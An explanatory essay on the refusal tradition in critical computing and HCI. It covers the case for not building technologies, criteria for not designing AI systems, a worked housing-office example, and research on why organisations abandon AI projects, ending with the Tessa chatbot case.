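# Refusing to Build: The Refusal Tradition in Critical Computing and Frontier AI

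## What does it mean to refuse a technology?

In the study of computing and society, refusal is a deliberate decision not to build, use, take part in or supply data to a technology. Examples include a design team that drops an app after finding it would do no good, a patient who will not let a hospital pass on her records, an illustrator who keeps her drawings from companies that train image generators, and a town council that turns down a data centre. Much of the thinking about refusal comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and how designers should shape systems for them. Much of the rest comes from critical computing, which questions the assumptions, power relations and effects of computing instead of only improving its products. Some researchers in these fields hold that refusing can be the right result of good work.

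Most of their cases involve a single product or community. Some people now want to refuse the most capable AI systems in the world, and it is not obvious that the reasons that held for an app or a village also apply to those systems.

### A field that expects designs

HCI grew up around making things. Anthropologists who joined the field brought ethnography, the method of learning how people live by spending long periods among them. It became customary for their field studies to end with a section headed "Implications for Design", which tells engineers how to use the findings. The anthropologist Rebekah Cupitt gives an example in *What the $@#! is an "implication for design"?*, a post on CASTAC's blog about the anthropology of technology. A deaf employee cannot hear the fire alarm. Researchers confirm this in a laboratory and conclude that the alarm needs a signal people can feel, so engineers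 produce a device that vibrates. Cupitt's photograph shows such devices at a Swedish company in 2010. Deaf staff had to put one on every morning and take it off to recharge every evening, while their hearing colleagues had no such routine. The implication was sound, but it did not account for this extra work.

In *Implications for Design* (2006), Paul Dourish criticized the custom itself. He reported, from informal evidence rather than a count of reviews, that reviewers tended to mark down field studies that lacked the section, complaining that the work was interesting but of no use to designers. He objected that the custom treats the ethnographer as a means of delivering facts from the field to designers, when the value of the method lies in interpretation. He also thought it let designers decide which research counts. He cited Daniel Miller and Don Slater's study of the internet in Trinidad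 as one example of research that is valuable without a list of features. Miller and Slater showed that Trinidadians, many of whose relatives had emigrated, went online to carry on being Trinidadian together, which undercut the common idea of a "virtual" world apart from the real one.

In the middle of this argument, Dourish remarks that the most useful outcome of a study may be to recommend "what should not be built". He gives the point one sentence in a ten-page paper and does not develop it. He also calls design advice a perfectly good thing for an ethnography to contain. He made room for refusal more than he argued for it, since a study that must offer a product idea to get past reviewers cannot conclude that nothing should be built. Eric Baumer and Six Silberman later called such a finding an "implication not to design".

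### Refusal and its neighbours

Imagine a secondary school that is considering an AI system for marking essays, and then a school down the road that already has one.

Non-use means not using a technology. At the second school, one pupil never opens the system because she has no laptop at home, and one teacher keeps to his red pen out of habit. Resistance means working against a technology that is already in use. Teachers there quietly overwrite the machine's marks, and pupils feed it nonsense to show how badly it grades. Refusal happens at the first school if staff and parents decide that the school will not buy the system, or will not hand over pupils' essays to train it. Finally, a pupil asks the system to write her essay and gets a message that it cannot help with that.

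AI developers also call that last event a refusal, and the word usually has this sense in writing about chatbots. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) define it as a response in which a language model declines a user's request to follow safety and ethical standards. They asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social and political topics, and the models declined between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. They also note that critical scholars use the word for something else. When a chatbot declines, a company's policy limits what a customer can get from a product the customer is already using, but nobody has refused the product itself.

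Non-use is the broadest of these ideas and the one that HCI studied first. Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User* (2009), complained that the field had treated people who do not use a technology as people who do not use it yet. They sorted non-use into six forms:

- lagging adoption, where people have not got round to it;
- active resistance;
- disenchantment, a grudging or partial use coloured by nostalgia;
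- disenfranchisement, where poverty, disability or location shuts people out;
- displacement, as when one villager owns the telephone and relays messages for everyone else;
- disinterest.

Resistance appears there as a kind of non-use, so the terms overlap in the literature, though not in the school example. *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use* (Baumer, Burrell and colleagues, 2015) loosened the categories further by describing non-use as something people do from moment to moment rather than as a fixed identity. The Amish, famous for shunning technology, take up some devices and leave others after weighing them as a community. Many people give up social media for Lent and then go back. Some non-users, such as blind people who have never heard of a device that might help them, did not choose to go without it.

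That last group matters for any claim about refusal, because choice and exclusion can look the same from outside. *Transient Non-Use* (2026), a study based on interviews with 32 people who had migrated through the US-Mexico border, treats the two separately for this reason. Some participants were offline because of their circumstances, and others avoided a system on purpose. Researchers therefore can't tell how many people refused a service from the number who use it, and have to ask non-users why they don't. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), several job seekers explained that they left AI out of their applications because they did not want employers to screen them with AI, which makes their non-use a refusal.

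Resistance and refusal are harder to distinguish. *Resistance in the data-driven society* defines resistance as intentional action against someone or something and traces it to a refusal to conform, which makes the two nearly the same. Anthropologists distinguish them more sharply, and HCI researchers have begun to adopt their distinction, for instance in *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), a study of older Korean immigrants. In this account, resistance presumes a hierarchy in which a subordinate pushes back against a superior, while people who refuse act as equals who may decline the relationship. The Luddites, whose name is now an insult for anyone who dislikes gadgets, were resisting in this sense. Satchell and Dourish, following the historian E. P. Thompson, recount that these nineteenth-century English textile workers did not object to new machines as such,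 but broke looms in anger at the free market that was destroying their old system of prices.

The anthropologists' account of refusal has a weakness when applied to technology, because people can act as equals without being treated as equals, and they may lose a job or a service if they say no. In *Data Refusal From Below*, a study of people refusing data systems, Zong and Matias therefore ask whether each refusal makes change possible and whether it can reduce or spread the penalties that refusers face. They also ask about timing, since some people refuse in response to a past harm and others to prevent a future one.

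### Where the idea comes from

The anthropologist Audra Simpson developed the idea in her work on the Mohawks of Kahnawake, a reserve in southern Quebec to which she belongs. She studied who counts as a member of the community, a question Canadian law had made bitter. Under the Indian Act, a Native woman who married a white man lost her legal status, while a white woman who married a Native man gained it. In the mid-1980s Canada restored the Native women's status and let each reserve write its own membership rules. Kahnawake adopted a code that required 50% Mohawk "blood", and people there fought over it.

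*On Ethnographic Refusal* (Simpson, 2007) includes part of an interview with a man whom the code kept off the membership list. When Simpson asked about the law and its effects, he repeatedly answered that "no one seems to know". She knew that he and everyone else in Kahnawake did know. She took his refusal to answer as a request to leave the matter there, so she stopped pressing and also refused to put the details in her article. Among other things, she asked herself who would benefit from the telling and whether she could do this "and still come home".

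They reflect a larger refusal by the community. Simpson's later essay, *Consent’s Revenge* (2016), describes Mohawks who decline to vote or pay taxes as Canadians or Americans would, because doing so would move them out of their own nation and into someone else's. As a result, they face longer waits at the border and awkward scenes with cashiers. Simpson did not want to call this resistance, because she thought the word leaves the state at the centre, with the power to decide what matters. The people she wrote about held that they had never consented to the state's authority, and they were not asking it for better terms.

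In *R-Words*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang turned Simpson's practice into an argument about research in general. They observe that social scientists assume they should study any problem they see, though often no study is needed. The researcher may already know what she wants to say, may be trying to persuade people who will never listen, or may want an old point repeated in the voices of young people or elders. In those cases, a letter, a billboard or a work of art might do more. Dourish had made a similar complaint, that HCI customarily treats design as the natural end-point of research.

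Tuck and Yang go further and argue that universities do not deserve some kinds of knowledge. Their main case is the Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. A researcher at Arizona State University had the tribe's permission to take blood for work on diabetes. She and her students also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins, and some of the results contradicted the tribe's own knowledge, which was relevant to its land claims. The samples led to more than two dozen publications before the tribe won a settlement. Taken alone, the case does not fully support Tuck and Yang's claim, because the researcher exceeded her permission, which ordinary consent rules already forbid. Their stronger point is that individual consent to every study would still not have been enough. A person's DNA also belongs to relatives and descendants who signed nothing, and Tuck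 and Yang think the same is true of a community's stories.

They also insist that refusal is "not just a 'no'", because it can redirect attention, for example from the people whom researchers study to the institutions that study them. Later writers call a refusal that makes room for an alternative "generative", and feminist scholars of data have built on this idea. But Tuck and Yang end by cautioning that "all refusal is particular", and they warn against applying Indigenous ideas of sovereignty to other settings or using them as a metaphor. A software engineer who turns down a project is not acting for a nation whose treaties were broken, so she cannot claim the authority that refusal has at Kahnawake. She can still ask Tuck and Yang's questions, whether anyone needs this work and who has the right to permit it, but she has to justify her answers on her own grounds.

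### Frontier AI and the places to say no

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and in late 2026 the leaders are American. Arena is a website that ranks models by having people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. In its mid-November ranking, Google models held the top three places, Meta's best model came fourth and Anthropic's newest came seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a separate set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

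Chinese companies are close behind. The highest-placed Chinese model on Arena, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd, 39 points behind the leader. Under the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons. Arena measures people's preferences rather than what a model can do, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its business.

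Developers of such models need five things, and other people control a good part of each:

- **Data.** Models learn from text, images and code that people have made, and from records of what users do. Writers, artists, patients and whole communities can try to withhold theirs.
- **Computing power.** Training takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Chipmakers can decline to sell them, cloud companies can decline to rent them out, and governments can block their export.
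- **Staff.** Researchers and engineers can leave, strike or turn down a particular project.
- **Sites.** The chips sit in data centres, which need land, electricity, cooling and usually a permit, so residents and councils have a say.
- **Money.** Investors supply some of it and customers the rest. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, which means that a decision not to use a product is also, in a very small way, a decision not to fund the next one.

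A refusal at one of these points may not hold if someone else agrees to supply what was refused. Z.ai is on a United States trade blacklist, yet *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reported that the company's GLM-5.2 ran on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and led the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download.

People who refuse frontier AI may want to halt it or to narrow it. Halting stops the development of more capable general models. Narrowing forbids or limits particular uses, inputs or kinds of system and lets the rest continue. A school that won't have essays marked by machine is narrowing, whatever happens to the underlying model, and so is a novelist who keeps her books out of the training data. A refusal by every chipmaker to supply any developer would come close to a halt. A halt is harder to write as a rule because the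 frontier changes from month to month. Three new models entered the upper part of Arena's ranking in a single week of November. A halt therefore needs a fixed line, such as a ceiling on computing power or on measured ability. A ban on machine marking needs no such line, and any parent can find out whether the school has kept to it.

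## When do design researchers conclude that a technology should not be built?

Dourish mentioned recommending "what should not be built" but offered no method for doing so. Baumer and Silberman began to develop one in their 2011 paper, *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*. They had noticed that HCI researchers often studied how a system failed but rarely concluded that a computer had been inappropriate from the start. So they wrote three questions for designers to ask about a proposal. Most of their examples came from projects that use computing to help people live more sustainably.

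### Three questions

One test is whether people could handle the situation just as well with simple tools, or with none. At a panel on food and sustainability, someone had suggested placing temperature sensors around a garden to find the warm spots for tomatoes and the cool ones for greens. Baumer and Silberman pointed out that gardeners have made such decisions for hundreds of years. Sensors need testing and maintenance, they break outdoors, and somebody has to dispose of any toxic chemicals they contain. A gardener could instead ask the neighbours, who know the local rain and soil, and doing so might also build a community. However, Baumer and Silberman allow that sensors might raise the yield and still prefer the neighbours, without weighing the extra vegetables against the extra work. Once people agree on what they want from the garden, the question can be answered, and they could learn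 a good deal by trying both methods on separate plots for a season.

Baumer and Silberman also ask whether a technology would cause more trouble than the situation it is supposed to improve. One research team had designed a handheld device for taking notes in church. Churchgoers already took notes and wanted to look at them later, but they hesitated because they thought that operating something like a computer during a service might disturb the "inner stillness" of worship. They could weigh that risk for themselves against the benefit, which was at most handier notes. The question is much harder when the harm falls on someone else. Their other example is the phone app that encourages people to eat local food or take the bus, when phones themselves require mining and data centres and end up as toxic waste. They suggest that this may be contradictory, but they give no figures for the harm or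 the benefit, and an app on a phone that somebody already owns does far less damage than a new phone.

Finally, design researchers ask whether the technology solves the problem itself or only a version that a computer can handle. A carbon calculator will show that a hybrid car emits less than an ordinary one. But it leaves out the disposal of the hybrid's battery, which does a different kind of damage that nobody can convert into tonnes of carbon, and it does little to make the user consider a bicycle or a bus pass. Eighteenth-century foresters similarly calculated the most timber a forest could yield year after year, but ignored the birds, fungi and rotting wood. The soil lost its nutrients, disease spread and the trees failed.

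Every calculation leaves something out, so an omission alone is not a reason to stop. The designer also has to ask whether the missing part would change the decision. An emissions calculator is enough for someone who must buy a car and cares only about its exhaust, but it leaves out most of what matters to a town choosing between a wider road and a tram line.

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design*, a blog post from the following month, Baumer (2011) described the paper as meant "first and foremost to be part of a conversation", so its questions are not a pass-or-fail test. The paper proposes that researchers be as ready to report that computing does not suit a situation as they are to report design ideas, and that they publish abandoned prototypes with the reasons for abandoning them. "We built it and people hated it" is of little use unless the researchers can explain where, when and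 why it failed. Baumer and Silberman also propose studies of technological "extravention", the reverse of an intervention, in which researchers remove a device from a setting and watch what changes. A school might, for example, switch off its essay-marking system for a term.

Their last proposal is headed "Don't Stop Building". Both had built systems, and they wanted their colleagues to build fewer and to choose cases where computing is particularly apt. They judged each proposed technology separately and did not object to technology in general.

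### Undesign

A designer who concludes that a technology does not belong somewhere may still have work to do, especially if the technology is already there. Pierce, in *Undesigning Technology*, published in 2012, calls this work undesign: the intentional negation of technology as a part of design. He built on the design theorist Tony Fry's "elimination design", which aims to get rid of unsustainable things, and extended it to technology that does social harm. He arranges undesign along a spectrum, according to how much of the technology goes:

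- **Inhibition** makes particular uses harder, as a speed bump does for fast driving.
- **Displacement** takes a technology out of its usual place and so breaks a routine. A family might move the television out of the living room.
- **Erasure** eliminates an existing technology. Pierce's example, from a book by Noel Perrin, is the samurai culture of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Japan, which gave up the gun for the sword.
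- **Foreclosure** stops a technology that has not fully emerged, as some opponents of genetically modified food hoped to do.

This spectrum includes several narrower kinds. Exclusion is foreclosure in one place, as when a café owner leaves out Wi-Fi and power sockets so that customers will talk to each other. Removal is erasure in one place. A designer can also replace a technology, restore an older one (blankets and warm clothes instead of space heaters), or add features that limit a product's use, such as cabinet doors that close over a television. In safeguarding, designers identify a group or activity that a technology would harm and campaign to keep the technology out. Pierce also asks, as a provocation, whether declining to design mobile phones could count as a design action.

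Pierce gives no rule for deciding when to do any of this, and refers readers to Baumer and Silberman's questions. He does show that some refusals need more power than others. The café owner can exclude laptops on her own authority. Erasure and foreclosure need nearly everyone's cooperation, and Pierce thought it debatable how far a free society could erase a technology. In his terms, people who want to halt frontier AI want foreclosure, while those who want to narrow it mostly want exclusion and inhibition.

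### Systems that do not work

Later criteria come mainly from people who study machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. In 2019, researchers on fairness in such systems described a "solutionism trap", the failure to see that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology. An engineer who starts with a model and keeps expanding it to include more of its social setting never asks whether to build it. The researchers gave two warning signs. The first is that the situation is too complex to model, or depends on things nobody can measure, so a rough approximation is as likely to make matters worse as better. Engineers can investigate that. The second is that people still disagree about what would be fair, so writing the code would settle a live political argument. But people disagree about fairness in nearly every public programme, and written rules settle such arguments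 too, so this sign alone would rule out most government software. Such disagreement is better evidence that somebody other than the engineer should decide.

The question of who decides came up the next year at a conference in Barcelona, in a 90-minute session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*. In the abstract, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) described a practitioner who has to work out whether a task is morally acceptable. They asked whether she should rely on intuition and what she could cite to her superiors, who typically make the decision without her. They also asked whether a moratorium is a rejection of the technology or a wait for rules. The programme listed academics and speakers from Google, Facebook and OpenAI. The organisers were collecting questions, so the session would have clarified which criteria practitioners lacked without supplying them.

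Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that the first question about a system is whether it works, because people can weigh its harms against its benefits only if it does. They thought that critics of AI often skipped this question and accepted sellers' claims about what a product could do. From a database of more than 800 incidents, which journalists had helped to compile, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm. Idaho, for example, used a formula to set the amount of Medicaid help for people with developmental disabilities. When recipients reported drastic cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret. A court ordered its disclosure, which revealed that the developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. Staff who reviewed appeals felt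 they had no authority to question the result.

Better engineering might have fixed much of that. Outright refusal is supported by the category of failure that Raji and colleagues call impossible tasks. Some are conceptually impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal, because the two are unrelated. Others are practically impossible because the necessary data do not exist. Raji and colleagues note that a task can be practically impossible for one developer but feasible for another with better records, so a refusal on this ground may be temporary.

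The researchers chose the 283 incidents because they were failures, so the incidents cannot show what share of AI systems fail. Their low opinion of language models also dates from 2022, and the models have improved a great deal since. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) nevertheless reproduced their list of failures in its account of general-purpose AI. A more capable model can clean up messy records, but it cannot recover facts that an agency never wrote down.

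### Predicting a person's future

Some systems work as their makers describe but are still a poor basis for decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to a whole class of them, in which machine learning is used to predict a future outcome and the prediction is used to make a decision about the individual concerned. In the paper's example of college admissions, this definition covers a model that forecasts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best forecasts. It excludes a fixed minimum test score, which involves no machine learning; a model that imitates past admissions officers, which doesn't predict a future outcome; and a model that ranks whole high schools, which doesn't assess individuals. The definition is quick to apply from a description of the system, though there are borderline cases, such as a score that an official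 treats as one factor among several.

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to systems of this kind:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student whom the model expects to drop out may be moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't keep her.
- The model predicts a stand-in for what people care about, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The data come from somewhere else. Developers trained one US pre-trial tool on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, and some courts used it where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common, so they detained too many people.
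- Social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, had 137 facts to work with, and a simple formula with two did nearly as well.
- Adjusting the algorithm cannot remove unequal errors. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both groups will wrongly flag people more often in one of them.
- Proper appeals take explanations and staff, which eat into the savings.
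- People learn to game the score.

To see how widely the objections apply, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight consequential ones in detail, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They found some evidence for all seven objections in every case, but 34 of those 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance tool. They attribute this partly to companies disclosing little. The overall evidence is suggestive, and it is much stronger for COMPAS and a Pennsylvania county's child-welfare tool, which many outsiders have studied, than for the other six.

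They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default. A developer may still go ahead after answering the objections, which they set out in 27 questions, but critics should not have to prove harm afresh each time. A travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday needs little justification. More is needed when a government makes the decision, the person has no alternative, a mistake would be severe, or the system imposes burdens such as detention rather than offering opportunities.

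Defenders of prediction fairly reply that the older methods are bad too. Human judgement is inconsistent and biased, and officials rarely test their rules, which interest groups often bend in their favour. Wang and colleagues answer that simple formulas can often match machine learning, and that officials can test rules if they choose to. They also suggest a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard and makes it clear that nobody can predict who will do best. But they concede that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. Baumer and Silberman's question about the neighbours and the garden applies here too, with much more at stake.

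### Asking before building

Most published advice on designing AI well applies after someone has decided to use AI. According to *GreenZ* (2026), a framework for sustainable digital products, this is true of the best-known guidelines for human-AI interaction, while Google's guidebook has only a short prompt on whether AI adds value. *GreenZ* includes a model for deciding whether a given step in a product needs AI. The timing matters because, as *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) points out, designers have the most influence at the concept stage, where they also have the least structured help.

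*Ask before you Build* (Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) describes a Montreal team that planned to detect human trafficking by running machine learning over online escort advertisements. The team first worked through five steps, which it calls Radical Questioning: define the problem, identify the people it involves, learn the context, map the ethical concerns, and return to those people for criticism, with a readiness to stop. They asked who benefits from treating trafficking as something to detect. They learned that Canadian trafficking law is often used against migrant sex workers, that software flagging "suspicious" advertisements could bring the police to people working by choice, and that some survivors feared the courts more than their traffickers. They dropped detection and turned to a tool that helps survivors keep evidence, with survivors on its advisory board.

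This is one team's account of its own project, which ended with a different tool rather than no tool. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the steps do not dictate an answer, and that a team unwilling to change its goals can go through them just for show.

Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, tried an approach closer to commercial practice. They had AI professionals compare many product ideas side by side, weighing benefits against technical, financial, ethical and user-acceptance risks, and aimed to get through 10 to 20 ideas in two hours. The professionals welcomed ethical concerns at this stage and agreed on low-risk, high-benefit ideas. But because the method compares ideas only with each other, a team with 20 bad ideas could still choose the least bad one. The professionals also said they did not often brainstorm new products, which suggests that the people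 given such tools may not be the ones who choose what to build.

With other tools, teams record their reasoning, so critics can point to a weak justification. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, wrote questions to help teams consider and document whether a model measures what they think it measures. Teams that use the toolkit in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act start by analysing their problem and justifying the use of AI.

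### A tool for a small housing office

Suppose 400 families ask a county housing office for help with rent each winter, and the office has money for 50. A contractor offers to build a model that scores each family's risk of entering a homeless shelter within a year. The office would give the money to the 50 families with the highest scores.

The system would meet Wang and colleagues' definition because it would use machine learning to predict a future event and make decisions about individual families based on that prediction. The contractor has to justify it because a public body would run it, the families have no alternative, and a mistake could make someone lose their home.

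The office could also answer Raji and colleagues' question if it could get enough evidence. The contractor could train a trial version on earlier winters and check it against last winter's families. The 50 who got money would help little with this check, because the money may be what kept them housed. Suppose 20 of the other 350 entered a shelter. If the model had put 12 of those 20 near the top of its list, and a plain rule such as "eviction notices first" had caught nine, the difference of three families could easily be luck. The same comparison also helps answer the low-tech question, and the plain rule costs nothing to run. A large city could settle the matter with thousands of cases, but the small office probably can't, and the city's results may not hold for the office's families.

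The remaining questions are for the office to discuss. Shelter records miss families who sleep in cars or on relatives' sofas, so the model would substitute an easier problem for homelessness, and the staff have to judge how much that matters. Families might stop telling caseworkers about debts or violence at home if they thought the information was used to score them, and the only way to find out beforehand is to ask them. Staff may also disagree about whether the money should go to the families in the worst trouble or to those it would be enough to save. Software cannot settle that for them, and an office that began with the model would fall into the solutionism trap here. Questions like those of Nair and colleagues would show who wanted the tool, and whether any family or caseworker did. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a framework for outside assessors, includes interview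 questions for an agency's leaders about why they began work on an AI system for homelessness and which non-AI alternatives they considered.

On these facts, the office should turn the contractor down. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) would class that decision as non-development, and buying the model and later switching it off as abandonment. In Pierce's terms, turning the contractor down is an exclusion, since it keeps scores out of rent decisions and leaves the office's other software alone. If the office had already bought the model, it could try an extravention by running one winter without it.

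The same criteria would probably allow a different tool. Suppose the office wants a language model to turn its letters into plain Spanish. The model wouldn't predict anyone's future, a bilingual caseworker could check a batch of letters in an afternoon, and the low-tech alternative is a translator the office may not be able to afford.

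## What makes organisations stop building AI systems in practice?

When an organisation decides not to build an AI system, the decision leaves almost no public trace, so researchers who want to know why organisations give up on AI mostly see systems that were released and went wrong. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Shreya Chappidi and Jatinder Singh tried to get a fuller picture. They collected possible reasons from published work, looked for them in a database of public incidents, and then asked practitioners about their own projects. They covered both decisions not to develop a system and decisions to abandon one.

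### Six kinds of reason

Chappidi and Singh gathered 160 sources, including academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons they found into six categories:

- **Ethical concerns**, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, misuse, lost jobs and environmental damage.
- **Stakeholder feedback**, when users, employees, activists or the people whose data a system uses object to it. This category covers the effect of the objection itself, as when a company ignores a privacy risk until its customers complain.
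- **Development problems**, when a team can't get suitable data, can't measure the thing it wants to predict, or ends up with a model that performs badly.
- **Organisational dynamics**, when priorities change, no senior manager backs the project, or the client doesn't want the product.
- **Resource constraints**, meaning too little money, time, computing power or expertise. They also include finding that it is cheaper to buy a system than to build one.
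- **Legal and regulatory concerns**, such as data protection, copyright, liability, and uncertainty about what new AI laws require.

The criteria that design researchers have proposed for not building mostly fall under ethical concerns and development problems, and they barely cover cases where a manager loses interest.

### Public controversies and quiet failures

Chappidi and Singh took their public cases from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing the organisation's response for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal" and found 143 entries. They removed 52 of these, including cases where the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, fewer than one in 20 entries. Organisations had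 dropped 77 of the 91 after deploying them.

For the survey, they recruited people who commission, design, build or monitor AI systems, through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 who gave usable answers together described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, five that had gone ahead although the respondent thought the project should have been stopped, and 23 that the respondent considered justified. The table counts the 12 and the five together.

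| Reason | Abandoned systems in the database (of 91) | Projects in the survey (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 | 14 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 9 |

One case can have several reasons. The database figures come from the text of the paper. Its summary table differs a little, with 10 cases of organisational dynamics instead of three and slightly fewer for feedback, law and development, but the pattern is the same.

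The two columns largely answer different questions. A system enters the database because somebody complained about it in public, and reporters are more likely to hear about bias than about an overspent budget. About half of the 81 ethical cases involved discrimination, and about half involved privacy or security. Outsiders also rarely see an organisation's accounts or internal arguments, which probably explains why money and management hardly appear in the database column.

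Of the 12 projects that survey respondents' organisations abandoned, at least 11 had development problems, and only one got as far as deployment. In four of them, the team had no reliable record of the right answers for training or testing the model. Two of those teams carried on until they were retraining or evaluating the model, though they could have asked about the data at the start. Few respondents described a formal process for deciding whether to build.

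Ethical concerns played a part in three of the 12, and each of those also had development problems. The closest case to a principled refusal involved a tool for spotting high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels. The team worried about discrimination, privacy and people's loss of control, and the people it consulted advised against building the tool. But the team also had no way to measure what it wanted to predict. Respondents would have stopped five projects, but none of the respondents objected on ethical grounds. One had warned a client that a tool for extracting lease details might invent some of them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

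With 17 projects, one more ethical case would change the share by about six percentage points. Respondents were also recruited through professional networks and were more willing to report projects that continued than projects that stopped. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI projects end for ordinary internal reasons, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

A much larger survey, by the financial data and research company S&P Global (2025), suggests that organisations often abandon AI projects. It covered 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe, and found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier. On average, organisations scrapped 46% of projects between the trial stage and wide use. Respondents most often named data privacy (38%), security (38%) and cost (37%) as challenges with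 generative AI. These were general challenges, not reasons for ending a particular project, and respondents who named privacy may have been worried about customers or about fines. Models have also improved a lot since the survey in early 2025, so the failure rate may be quite different now.

### How a campaign ends a system

Organisations often need outside pressure before they will drop a system they have already launched. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted gone, including 16 targeted by campaigns outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 by the time of the study. The researchers chose cases with good public documentation and a spread of uses, so these figures are not a success rate. They also defined abandonment as stopping because of actual or possible harm, so a project that ran out of money would not count.

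They found that events in these campaigns fell into six stages: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A campaign can skip a stage or go back to one. One case they trace event by event is Tessa, a free chatbot that the American non-profit National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) launched in February 2022 to help people cope with worries about food and their bodies.

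Discovery is when the public learns that a system exists or may do harm. In May 2023 NPR reported that NEDA had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and that it intended to direct people to Tessa instead. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence by testing the system or finding out how its owners made decisions. Five days after the NPR report, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories and losing weight. These screenshots served as the diagnosis, although Johnson and colleagues do not mark a separate one on their timeline for Tessa.

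Dissemination happened through the same post, which went viral. The dialogue was short and bad-tempered. A NEDA vice-president commented that the activist was lying and asked for more evidence, then deleted and retracted the comment when other users reacted angrily. Two days after the post, NEDA announced its decision to shut Tessa down.

The death stage covers what happens afterwards, including whether the owner makes amends. Most of the 40 cases went poorly for the people affected at this stage. No owner compensated anyone for harm that wasn't financial, so people whom Tessa had told to diet got nothing. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. In Arkansas, an algorithm had cut disabled people's home care hours, and a settlement gave $460,000 to three plaintiffs and nothing to hundreds of others.

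Tessa lasted only a week after the NPR report. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products tend to be withdrawn faster than systems that officials use on people who may not know about them. Anyone could open Tessa and take a screenshot, whereas the public learned of Pittsburgh's trial of predictive policing about 20 months after it began. Stand-alone products are also easier to switch off. When a court struck down the Arkansas algorithm after three years, officials had to hurry to find another way to assess people's needs. Lawsuits were slow and expensive too. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's Medicaid formula spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on expert advice. In Oregon, by contrast, officials had been piloting a child-welfare screening tool for four years but decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

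Courts and new laws ended a minority of the abandoned systems. In most cases, the owner chose to stop, but few owners publicly explained why. Those that did often mentioned harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect other reasons too, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) faced a public relations problem over its chatbot, Tessa, while its critics objected on principle. Whatever NEDA's internal reasons for shutting Tessa down, doing so did not commit it to the view that a chatbot should never counsel people with eating disorders.

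### How often is principle the reason?

Researchers recorded which reasons were present in each case but not which one was decisive, so nobody can say what percentage of projects ended for each reason. The limited evidence suggests that principled objections from inside an organisation seldom end a project by themselves. Objections from outside have more effect, once a system is in use and its owner has to worry about its reputation or a court case.

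Government records fit this pattern. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical journalism in 24 and legal action in 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias were a factor in only 13. The researchers relied on experts and published accounts, so they too will have missed cancellations that nobody noticed.

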